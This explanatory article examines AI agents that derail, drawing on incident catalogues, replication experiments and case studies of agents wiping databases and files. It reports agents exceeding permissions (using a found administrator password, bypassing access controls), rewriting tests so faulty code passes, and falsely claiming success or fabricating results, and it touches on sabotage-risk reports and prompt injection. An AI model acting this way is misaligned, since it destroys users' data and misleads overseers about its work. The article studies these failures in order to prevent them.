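# Derailed AI agents as a source of accidents

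## Derailed agents and the argument that they are harmless

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. People use agents to write and test software, administer servers, analyse data and do everyday computer work. One way agents go wrong is derailment, in which an agent partway through a job loses track of what the user asked for, the rules the user set, or the actual condition of the system it is working on. Most writing on the dangers of AI concerns systems that hold steadily to a harmful aim and carry out a long plan to reach it. An agent that cannot keep its own task straight looks safe by comparison. There is a real argument for this view, and part of it is simple arithmetic, but it covers fewer kinds of harm than it seems to.

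### How an agent works

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, describes the parts of an agent. The language model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file by itself. The harness is a program around the model that gives it a list of tools (such as a file editor, a web browser, a database, or a shell that passes commands to the operating system), runs the tool calls the model writes, and enforces permissions.

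Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The harness sends the model this request along with descriptions of the tools. The model responds with a call to run the test. The harness checks whether the call needs the user's approval, runs it, adds the error message to the session record, and sends the record back to the model. The model then asks to read a file, then to edit it, then to run the test again. This cycle is called the agent loop, and an agent may repeat it hundreds of times in one run, which lasts from the first instruction until the agent stops. When an agent works on its user's own machine, its commands run with the user's privileges, so it can generally delete anything the user can.

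The record of a run is the model's only source of information about it. In a long run, the record outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with something shorter, typically a summary, so that the run can continue. The model no longer has access to anything the summary omits, which may include something the user prohibited. Zhong and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which a model ignores an instruction that is still in its context. A better model might stop ignoring such instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that compaction had removed.

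### What counts as derailment

An agent derails when its actions stop fitting its task, its instructions or the real state of the system. Derailment takes four forms, and a single run can include several of them.

The agent may act on false beliefs about the system, such as that a live database is a test copy, that a backup exists, or that its last command worked. Anthropic (2025) mentions in its pilot sabotage risk report that its model Claude Opus 4 tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. One agent in the collection of Zhong and colleagues erased a file and immediately announced that no problems had occurred.

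Lost instructions are harder to spot from outside, because the agent may keep working competently after a limit has dropped out of its context. Escalating repair tends to be more visible. The agent tries to fix an ordinary error, the fix breaks something else, and the next fix is bigger. In one report, an agent corrupted a settings file while installing a component, then deleted the file, along with all the user's server configurations and access tokens.

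In the fourth form, looping, the agent repeats an action that has already failed or redoes work that it has finished. Simply repeating a failed action has probably become less common. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, read transcripts of failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and by a later model. They found that the later model was much better at adapting to mistakes, while the older one tended to try the same thing again.

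Two other kinds of failure can cause the same damage as derailment. Suppose a company asks an agent to free disk space on a server and tells it to leave the backups alone. In a derailed run, compaction drops the sentence about the backups, and the agent finds the large folder of old files that holds them and deletes it. In overreach, the agent acts coherently in service of the task but goes beyond what the user allowed. For example, it remembers all its instructions but discovers that its account isn't permitted to delete the old logs, so it deletes them using an administrator's password it finds in a configuration file. An agent can also coherently pursue a wrong goal. If it picked up an aim of its own in training, such as staying in operation, it might use this job and every similar one to hide copies of itself on the company's machines while reporting that the disk is clean.

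The differences matter for prevention, because a reminder about the backups would have stopped the derailed agent but not the other two. They also matter for reading developers' reports. In September 2026, Anthropic described rare cases in which its model Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The company puts these at under 0.01% of the completions it monitored and judges that they served the user's task rather than any independent goal. By that description, they are cases of overreach, since the model had not lost track of its task.

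### The argument that derailed agents are harmless

The strongest form of the argument concerns the most serious harms people fear from AI agents, such as sabotaging safety research or copying a model out of its developer's computers. These harms take many steps, and staff or monitoring software could stop the agent along the way. The agent has to get each step right and direct them all toward one goal, and a derailed agent does neither. Its errors are too scattered to form a plan. They also leave traces, so engineers may notice clumsy attempts before a competent one occurs. If this is correct, unreliability works as a safeguard, whatever the agent's goals.

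The main sources defend parts of the argument that derailed agents are harmless, each part for a narrower purpose. None defends the unqualified claim that these agents do no damage.

The part of the argument about goals comes from *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which disputes the claim that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity or take control of the future from it. That claim depends on systems that pursue an objective very consistently, because only such a system has reason to seize whatever resources would help. Grace points out that a machine can make some outcome more likely in many situations without taking every effective opportunity to bring it about. She calls such machines pseudo-agents. One weak pseudo-agent she imagines is built from a huge number of if-then reflexes. It tidies a house dependably but never searches for strange new ways to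 do so, and nothing in it pushes it to become more coherent. She then describes a world in which weak goal-directedness is normal and there are many "vaguely agentic things, but they don't pose much of a problem".

That sentence comes close to the harmlessness argument, but Grace wrote it in a list of possible gaps in someone else's case, and she allows that the gaps may be fillable. She is concerned with humans losing control of AI, not with accidents such as the loss of a company's files. Her tidying machine also does its job; it lacks a grand objective but does not lose track of its task. Even writers who expect AI to be incoherent do not conclude that it will be safe. Sohl-Dickstein compared the risks of incoherent AI to industrial accidents in a 2023 essay. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) took up the comparison after finding that the longer models reason or act,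 the less consistent their errors become.

The argument that agents are too unreliable to be dangerous comes from developers. The first of three claims in Anthropic's 2025 report was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than "tens of minutes" of autonomous action. The company inferred that the model would struggle with the many-step plans that most routes to catastrophe require. It added that a model attempting sabotage this difficult would fail visibly, and often enough for staff to notice the tendency. METR, an external reviewer of the report, listed the unreliability claim among those that weigh "against sabotage risks across the board".

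The reassurance that comes from limited capability weakens as agents improve, and later reports rely on it less. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, still counts the model's limits with complex long-term plans as reassurance, in combination with monitoring and security. But it also describes the model as able to do a wide range of tasks that take a human specialist hours, though not with full reliability. By April 2026, Anthropic no longer relied on general limits of capability in its case for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The only capability limits it still relied on were limits on acting covertly and reliably. According to Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August and cited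 recent cybersecurity incidents.

### The arithmetic of long plans

Suppose an agent has the same chance d of derailing at every step, the steps are independent, and the agent never recovers. To complete a plan of n steps, it must get through every step without derailing, so its chance of success is (1−d)^n.

| Chance of derailing per step (d) | 1 step | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
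| 1% | 99% | 61% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

With a 1% chance of error per step, the agent looks dependable over a handful of actions, but it has only about a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps and about a 0.7% chance of completing a 500-step plan. The table also shows that this protection disappears quickly as the error rate falls. At 0.1% per step, the agent completes the 500-step plan more often than it fails.

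Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a formula of this kind described METR's early data well when task length was measured in minutes of human working time instead of steps. Under this formula, each agent has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeds at a quarter of tasks twice that long. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that the agents of the time recovered poorly from earlier mistakes.

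A constant failure rate fit the data only roughly. It implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that it is only a quarter to a sixth. Success therefore drops faster at first than a constant failure rate predicts, and then more slowly. In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

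Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves cannot settle the matter. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. The long tasks that agents still complete are mostly the easy ones, so the average failure rate appears to fall with length even if it stays constant or rises within every task. When the 80% length is less than a quarter of the 50% length, a falling, a constant and a rising rate can all produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Using such runs in METR's data, Zhao finds some evidence against a constant or falling rate for five frontier models. This evidence depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in a newer release of the data the result changes with how METR obtained the human times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also reports a failure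 rate that accelerates over long runs.

So (1−d)^n is a baseline, not a forecast. If the rate rises during a run, long plans are even less likely to succeed than the table suggests, which strengthens the argument that derailed agents are harmless. If the rate falls, or if the agent notices and corrects its errors, long plans do better.

Retries are a more serious problem for the argument. The 0.7% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but over 100 independent attempts at the same 500-step plan, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 48%. A low success rate protects people only if somebody notices the failures and steps in, so the argument depends as much on the claim that botched attempts are visible as on the arithmetic.

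### Harm that takes one step

The calculation puts an upper bound on the probability of harms that require many correct steps. If a harm requires only one, the bound is 99%, which offers no protection. Even then, the bound applies only to harms the agent must succeed at causing. Accidents come from the steps that go wrong, and (1−d)^n has no term for the effects of those steps.

Zhong and colleagues give two examples of damage that required no plan. In one, an agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde. An unquoted tilde in a Unix shell stands for the user's home directory, and the agent failed to escape it, so the command deleted the home directory. In the other, a command with badly formed quotation marks wiped an entire drive.

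Anthropic's reports acknowledge the gap. The 2025 report finds strong reassurance against harms that need extended, highly reliable execution, but "less reassurance" against harms that could follow from one-off actions. The Opus 4.6 report's description of the threat includes the possibility that models "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". Both reports cover only actions that contribute to catastrophe, not ordinary accidents such as a deleted database. They are therefore not evidence that an unreliable agent is safe to leave alone with production data.

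The same arithmetic can support the opposite worry. With a 1% chance of derailing at each step, an agent on a 500-step job derails 99.3% of the time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one derailment in a thousand ends in a destructive command. Then out of 10,000 such runs, about 66 complete the job and about ten destroy something. The true rate depends on what the agent can reach when it derails and on whether anything can stop its command before it affects the data.

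## How often agents cause damage with no attacker involved

Public records of agent accidents cover only the runs that went wrong, so they cannot show how often agents cause damage. Some researchers collect and classify reports of damage to learn what kinds of accident happen. Others run agents in test environments and count the harmful runs, which gives a rate, but only for the situations they set up.

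Both kinds of study separate accidents from attacks. The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or email, and the agent follows them. An attacker can also publish a malicious tool for agents to install. In an incident without an attacker, the harm comes from the agent's own choice of action. This category is wider than derailment because it also includes overreach by agents that never lost track of their task.

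### Incidents in public reports

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that collects reports of agents causing harm and rebuilds the incidents as tests. AI agents do most of the work, including the web searches. Six rounds of searching found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. An agent then compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own account of the failure. It corrected 76 records, usually by changing a number, a date or a model name, and found two that conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a television series, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

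Of the 253 incidents, 199 were eligible for replication: a source confirmed them, an action the agent chose caused the harm, and reproducing them would not require training a model. Only 72 of the 199 caused harm in the real world. Another 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, 28 come from AI companies' evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports.

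Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and two were prompt injections. By contrast, 88 of the 89 demonstrations involved an attacker, and 76 involved prompt injection. Security researchers have mostly demonstrated a different problem from the one in reports of actual damage.

The figure of 62 depends on labels assigned by language models. Two models from different vendors labelled each incident, and a third settled their disagreements. When the third model relabelled the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the earlier labels, it agreed in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker. Even if all six disputed incidents were hidden attacks, accidents would still be a large majority.

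A bigger source of error is that some incidents are more likely than others to become public. A deleted database is easy to notice, but someone who steals a password through an agent has every reason to hide the theft. Zhong and colleagues found that the affected user never noticed in 8% of the file-misuse cases where they could tell. These were typically credential thefts that became public only because security researchers reported them. Attacks may therefore make up a larger share of the real damage than of the known incidents, where they account for ten of 72.

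Reported accidents are rising fast. Wang and colleagues count 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, an increase from about one a month to almost eight. Incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59 over the same periods. The count cannot show how much of the increase comes from agents becoming more accident-prone and how much from people using them more, giving them wider access or publicising failures more readily. It also depends on what AI companies disclose. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker across both years, 62 caused real-world harm, and nearly all the others come from companies' own evaluations.

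The share of accidents also depends on which incidents a catalogue includes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a catalogue that records how each agent failure happened and what harm it did. Wang and colleagues report that 92 of its 487 records (19%) are safety failures without an adversary. In ROGUE-AI, the share is 45% among eligible incidents and 86% among those with real-world harm.

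### Reports from users of coding agents

Coding agents account for 67 of ROGUE-AI's 199 eligible incidents, more than any other kind of agent. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied coding agents in more depth in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looking only at harm that arose during ordinary use. They took 16,586 GitHub issues (problem reports filed by users) from the repositories of 13 coding tools and models. Three language models filtered these by majority vote, leaving 789. Three people then read these and confirmed 547 as real safety failures, after removing set-up errors, feature requests and bugs with no practical effect.

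In 221 of the 547 incidents (40.4%), the agent violated a constraint or instruction from the user. In 134 (24.5%), it carried out a destructive operation, defined as an irreversible command that deletes data, code or system files without authorisation. In 100 (18.3%), it bypassed an access control, such as a list of forbidden commands or the boundary of its permitted folder. An incident can have several labels, so the shares cannot be added together. For example, an agent that deletes a folder it was told to leave alone counts under both of the first two.

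Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the incidents, nearly 60%, as high or critical on a five-point scale. "High" means severe damage that takes extensive manual work to repair, and "critical" means immediate and irreversible harm. This does not mean that 60% of all agent failures are severe, because people seldom file public reports about minor ones.

More than 65% of the incidents happened while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. The paper attributes this to the write access these jobs require. But people also ask coding agents to fix bugs very often, and the paper cautions that its percentages describe reported incidents, not the chance of failure per task. Comparing severity within each type of task supports the explanation better. About two-thirds of the reported failures in bug fixing and in set-up were high or critical in severity, while more than half of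 those in optimisation and documentation were less serious. How common each task is does not affect this comparison, though users' choices about what to report still could.

Their monthly figures do not show the steep growth seen in ROGUE-AI. The number of labels they assigned rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, then varied between 99 and 182 a month for the rest of the study.

Zhong and colleagues limited their study to files, but included attacks and security flaws as well as accidents. Their 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

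Of the 290 reports, 158 are incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 are exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 are weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated effect. Of the incidents and exploits, 44% involved writing to or overwriting files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaks of secrets.

Zhong and colleagues also assigned each report one or more causes. The model contributed to 168 reports, the harness to 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions to 105. These totals include the 83 weaknesses, and a gap in a harness's protections can be reported before it has harmed anyone, so the higher count for harnesses doesn't mean that they cause more actual damage than models do. The totals also cover more than accidents, since 21 of the reports involve prompt injection.

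None of these collections records how many runs ended harmlessly, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate. The 547 incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed would mean that about one run in 18 went badly wrong if they came from ten thousand runs, but only about one in 1.8 million if they came from a billion. Some accidents also go unreported, which makes the true number higher by an unknown amount. The counts can't be added together, because the studies cover overlapping periods and draw on some of the same kinds of source, so the same incident may appear in several of them.

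### Rebuilding incidents with a matched control

Experiments can supply the missing harmless runs. Wang and colleagues treat each incident report as a claim about cause and effect, with five parts: a task T, an environment E, a hazard H, an action a* and a harm h. The hazard is the feature of the environment that turns an ordinary action into a harmful one. In their running example, the task is to fix a software bug, and the hazard is a test suite that uses the production database, the one behind the live service. The action is running the tests, and the harm is the loss of the production records.

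A builder agent recreates the situation offline in two versions. The incident version contains the hazard. The matched control keeps the same task but removes the hazard, for example by making the tests use a temporary database. Researchers then run a model M repeatedly in both versions and estimate

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

For a model M, τ_M is the probability of harm when the experimenter puts the hazard in place minus the probability when the experimenter removes it. If six of 15 incident sessions end in harm and none of 15 control sessions does, the estimate of τ_M is 0.4. A positive value supports the report's account of the cause for that model.

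Several checks guard against a rigged test. A scripted reckless agent must be able to cause the harm in the incident version and must fail to cause it in the control. A reviewer model from a different vendor checks that ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard without added pressure or hints. After each session, code inspects the files, databases or messages to decide whether harm occurred, rather than relying on the agent's own account.

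Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each of five models three times in each version. Some replications recreate accidents and others attacks. The table shows the share of incident sessions that ended in harm.

| Model | All 108 replications | No attacker (48) | Attacker (60) | Untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection (43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 16% | 7% |
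| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 26% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 32% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 37% | 28% |

The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, which include attacks, and in at most 1% of control sessions. For accidents alone, the range is 20% to 31%. All five models did worse in the accident replications than in the prompt-injection ones, as Wang and colleagues stress, but accidents were not more harmful than attacks in general. Three of the five models caused more harm in the replications with an attacker than in those without, and malicious tools and packages fooled the models more often than anything else did.

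The rate in the controls is low partly because controls are designed to make the harm impossible. The low rate is good evidence that the hazard caused the harm in the incident sessions. It does not show that agents are 99% safe without such a hazard, because the code checks only for the harm that the original report described.

The rate in the incident sessions also depends on a trap being present, since every one of those sessions contained a trap modelled on a reported failure. The study does not measure how often such traps occur in ordinary work. If one job in 1,000 contains a trap and the agent falls into it a quarter of the time, one job in 4,000 ends in harm. If one job in ten contains a trap, the figure is one in 40.

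The harm rate of about 25% is an average, and an agent's chance of causing harm varies widely between replications. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, none did in 51, and they split on the other 39. Differences between replications account for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models for only 2%. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-luna 30 times on each of 15 replications, it caused harm every time in several and never in several others. The averages therefore depend heavily on which incidents the researchers rebuilt. They chose incidents to cover many kinds of failure, not in proportion to how often each kind occurs.

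The paper also reports that ROGUE-AI reproduced the original harm in 89% of its replications, or 96 of 108. The five models reproduced 57 of these, and older or weaker models reproduced another 23. The remaining 16 reproduced the harm only after the researchers changed the replication, for instance by allowing more turns or restoring a missing product detail.

In a later audit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same replications. It caused no harm in five replications where at least four of those models had. The audit covers only 63 of the 108 replications, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in the incident version of 30 and a set-up error left out another 15. The 95% confidence interval for the 12% figure is 9% to 18%, so the advantage over the best earlier model is uncertain.

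The short simulated sessions limit what the tests can show about derailment. Depending on the simulation, agents had at most 10 to 26 turns, and the median session lasted between three and 12. Real agents may take hundreds of steps. Failures that build up slowly, as an agent's record fills with errors or loses its early instructions, had little time to develop. The simulated tools seem to be less of a problem, at least for destructive actions. Wang and colleagues repeated ten replications involving such actions in two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, while the same models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 in the researchers' own simple harness.

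### Harmless requests that lead to damage

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for previously unreported accidents involving computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs as a person would. In one of their examples, a user asks for an account with restricted access to a machine, and the agent enables password logins for the entire system, which weakens its security.

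The researchers started from 66 harmless tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible accident and a slight rewording of the request that might make the accident more likely, for example by leaving out a constraint or giving the agent more freedom. Other models scored the proposals and rejected any that asked for the harm or did not sound like something a real user would write. This produced 361 starting requests. An agent then carried out each request while other models checked its actions for harm. If they found none, a model rewrote the request based on that attempt, and the agent tried again. The process stopped at the first harmful result or after ten rounds.

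With GPT-5 rewriting the requests, this search led Claude Haiku 4.5 to cause harm for 72.5% of the starting requests involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. For OpenAI's Operator, the figures were 81.6% and 67.8%. For Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, they were 85.0% and 86.7% on a smaller sample of 120 requests. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five runs. Only between 9% and 10% of Haiku's starting requests led to harm that the automatic evaluator rated high or critical.

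These rates measure how often a search succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often a typical request goes wrong. If each of ten attempts had an independent 12% chance of causing harm, at least one would cause harm about 72% of the time. The real attempts were not independent, because each rewrite was meant to improve on the previous attempt, and most of the successes needed at least one rewrite.

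The automatic evaluator also overcounted. Three researchers reviewed a sample of the results it had marked as harmful and confirmed 79.5% of them. If that share held for Haiku's operating-system requests, the 72.5% would fall to about 58%. A separate test better measures how risky the wordings are in themselves. The researchers took 117 requests that people had confirmed as harmful for Haiku or Opus and gave them to seven other agents without rewriting them further. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the requests led to harm in at least one of three runs. Slightly vague instructions can evidently lead many different agents to cause harm, although these requests had all done so once already.

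Jones and colleagues count only harm that an agent deliberately works towards after misreading what the user wants. They exclude plain mistakes, such as clicking Delete when the agent meant to click Save. Their results therefore concern overreach and misunderstood requests far more than derailed agents.

### Few recorded loops or runaway repairs

Looping and escalating repair rarely appear in the incident records, though they are probably what most people picture when they imagine a derailed agent. Al Hasan and Biswas label two of their 547 incidents as execution looping. Wang and colleagues attribute two of their 199 eligible incidents to failure escalation, their name for a repair that grows into the harm. In their replications of this kind of failure, only one of the five models caused any harm.

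The labelling rules explain part of this. Wang and colleagues give each incident a single root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. If an agent makes a series of increasingly drastic repairs and then deletes the wrong database, the incident is more likely to be labelled "wrong target" than "failure escalation". Al Hasan and Biswas counted some infinite loops under a broader category for exhausted computing resources, which has 14 incidents. Many loops must also go unreported as safety failures because they only waste time and money. The two pairs of cases are therefore best read as a minimum.

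Other forms of derailment are easier to find. Al Hasan and Biswas classed 89 incidents, about 16%, as contextual forgetting, where an agent loses track of the project's state or of limits set earlier in the session. The monthly count fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026, possibly because models with longer context windows came into wider use, though the authors could not confirm this. In ROGUE-AI, the most common cause of real-world harm is a wrong target, meaning an action on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount, with 23 of the 72 incidents. Unchecked authority comes next with 21. In those cases, the agent did roughly what the user asked but took a drastic step that would have needed someone's approval in a human organisation.

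## Acting on a false picture of the system

Wrong targets caused 23 of the 72 incidents (32%) with real-world harm in ROGUE-AI. Often the action would have been correct if the system had been in the state the agent assumed. Several accidents are documented well enough to show where such an assumption came from and how the agent could have tested it.

### How a false picture forms

An agent knows a system only through the text its tools return, and that text leaves most things out. A command that creates a folder may print nothing when it works. A directory listing gives the names of files but not their contents, and a database address doesn't show whether customers depend on the data. The agent fills these gaps by assuming whatever is usual. Those assumptions are mostly right, and no agent could finish a job if it inspected everything first.

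An agent might be asked to fix a bug in a project whose tests use the live database. It reads the faulty code and the tests, but not the settings file that holds the database address. Since most projects run their tests on a throwaway database, it assumes that this one does too. It runs the tests, which begin by emptying the tables. The output looks the same as it would in a harmless project, so the agent continues. If a test then fails because a record is missing, the agent may add sample records, and the live site will show invented customers. The agent's actions would be reasonable if its assumption about the database were true, but each one makes the damage harder to repair.

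Current models make this mistake often. When Wang and colleagues recreated an accident of this kind that had happened at the coding platform Replit, models deleted the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

Agents also tend not to notice the damage. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the file-misuse reports that show how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. In the other 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results or recovery steps.

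### The folder that Gemini CLI did not check

The best-known accident involving Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, happened on 21 July 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost the files in a folder he was using to try out the agent. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises the analysis he published a few days later.

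Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new one. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder while running inside it, and offered to create the new folder and move the files there. According to Gupta, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and began moving files to a folder that didn't exist.

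Gupta's explanation of the loss depends on how the Windows "move" command works. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. If nothing exists there, the command renames the file to the destination's name. Each file would therefore have received the same new name and overwritten the previous one, leaving only the last. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo its work. It looked for the files in the missing folder, failed, and told him that it had lost his data.

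The false belief was that the folder existed. According to Gupta, the missing precaution was a read-after-write check, in which a program reads back what it has just written. Listing the destination after the first command would have been enough to show that the folder was missing. If the agent's permissions prevented it from looking there, that would have been a reason to copy the files instead of moving them.

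How the files disappeared is less certain than most retellings suggest. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and that AI had helped him write the analysis. Several people disputed Gupta's explanation that the files were overwritten, in a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News that is reproduced on the site frontpage. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name. Another claimed that the command creates the missing folder, which contradicts both Gupta and the first objection. A third pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with the new folder's name, and that the session's output showed no such file.

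If the folder did exist, the agent's mistake was instead searching for it in the wrong place, and the files may have survived somewhere on the disk. Either way, the agent kept moving files without checking that the first ones had arrived.

### The old state file at DataTalks.Club

Terraform is a program that sets up servers, databases and networks in the cloud from a written description. It lists the resources it manages in a state file and uses this list to determine what to create or remove. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on the list unless it is limited to specific resources.

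In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he added the site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform of his organisation, DataTalks.Club. He had recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began building everything again. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

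Grigorev asked the agent to identify the new resources with AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then found that it couldn't finish the clean-up with the AWS tool. It reasoned that because Terraform had created the duplicates, removing them with "terraform destroy" would be cleaner and simpler.

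This argument relied on a state file that listed only the duplicates, but the file now in place listed the live course platform. The command deleted the database and its automatic backups, along with the network, the servers and the load balancers. One table held 1,943,200 rows of course data. AWS staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

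The danger came from supplying the missing state file halfway through the clean-up. If the file had stayed on the old computer, "terraform destroy" would probably have removed only duplicates. Fortune (2026) attributes the accident to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not the deletion.

Terraform has a built-in check that normally lists everything it is about to delete and waits for confirmation. The course database would have appeared in that list, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait. Asking him to approve "terraform destroy" by name would hardly have helped. He had read the agent's reason for using the command and found it logical, and its name is the same whether the state file lists ten duplicates or a business's entire infrastructure.

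Such checks can be worth making even though most of them find nothing. Suppose an agent's assumption is wrong once in a thousand commands, and each error causes a 24-hour outage. The expected loss is then 86,400 seconds divided by 1,000, or about 86 seconds per command. A check that reliably catches the error is worth making if it takes less time than that. The error rate is only an illustration, and the calculation does not include the possibility of permanent data loss.

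### The live database that Claude Opus 5 reset

The third case involves a newer model and a command that sounds harmless. Antipov (2026) retells a developer's Reddit post from July 2026 in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems with the site's content and database structure.

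The agent used Prisma, which manages a database's structure through migrations, files that each record one change. It ran "prisma migrate diff", which compares two versions of a structure. For this, Prisma can use a shadow database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from the migrations. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations.

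The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 configurations for its comparison pages, and its users, reviews and likes. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild and refill the site.

Antipov describes the error as mistaking the live environment for a temporary one. Judging by the command, the agent may instead have known that the database was live but not that Prisma empties any database it is given under the "shadow" option. The command's name contains "diff", which makes it sound as though it only reads. Comparing the shadow address with the live site's address would have exposed the first error, and reading the option's documentation would have exposed the second. Creating an empty database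 to use as the shadow would have prevented the loss in either case.

### Slips inside a single command

Losses can occur without a long chain of inference. In the case of the file named "~", the agent was right about the file's existence and name. But the shell expands the tilde before running the deletion command, so the command never receives the name the agent wrote. Putting "echo" in front of the command would have printed the expanded path without deleting anything, and writing the name as "./~" would have referred to the file itself.

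Deletions that start too high in the folder tree are especially damaging because permissions protect system files, which anyone can reinstall, but not the user's own documents when the agent runs with the user's privileges. A blog post by Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, describes a report from October 2025 in which Claude Code ran a deletion from the root of the file system. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages as the agent reached system folders.

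An agent can also wrongly believe that it has copied files. Zhong and colleagues include a report of an agent that destroyed irreplaceable personal documents in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Such a loss can happen when iCloud keeps a document's contents on Apple's servers and leaves only a small placeholder file on the computer. If an agent copies the placeholders, the new folder has the right number of files with the right names, so the copy looks complete. If the agent then deletes the originals, iCloud normally deletes them from the server as well. Comparing file sizes or opening a few of the copies before deleting the originals would reveal the problem.

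### What kinds of wrong action agents take

Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 of their 290 reports to a wrong action by the model, meaning one that doesn't match what the user intended. They divide these reports into three types, and a report can belong to more than one.

| Type of wrong action | Reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deleting files that the user asked to archive or rename; changing a test so that faulty code passes |
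| Wrong scope | 50 | Searching the whole home directory for a file in the project; deleting all of a project's code when asked to delete only the files the agent had created |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Leaving a tilde unescaped; wiping a drive through malformed quotation marks |

These figures don't measure how often agents held false beliefs. An agent that rewrites a test to hide a bug may understand the system perfectly. An agent that deletes all of a project's code may have lost track of which files it created, as happened with the duplicates at DataTalks.Club, or it may have disregarded the limit. Incorrect tool use, the smallest type, most clearly involves a mistaken picture of what a command does.

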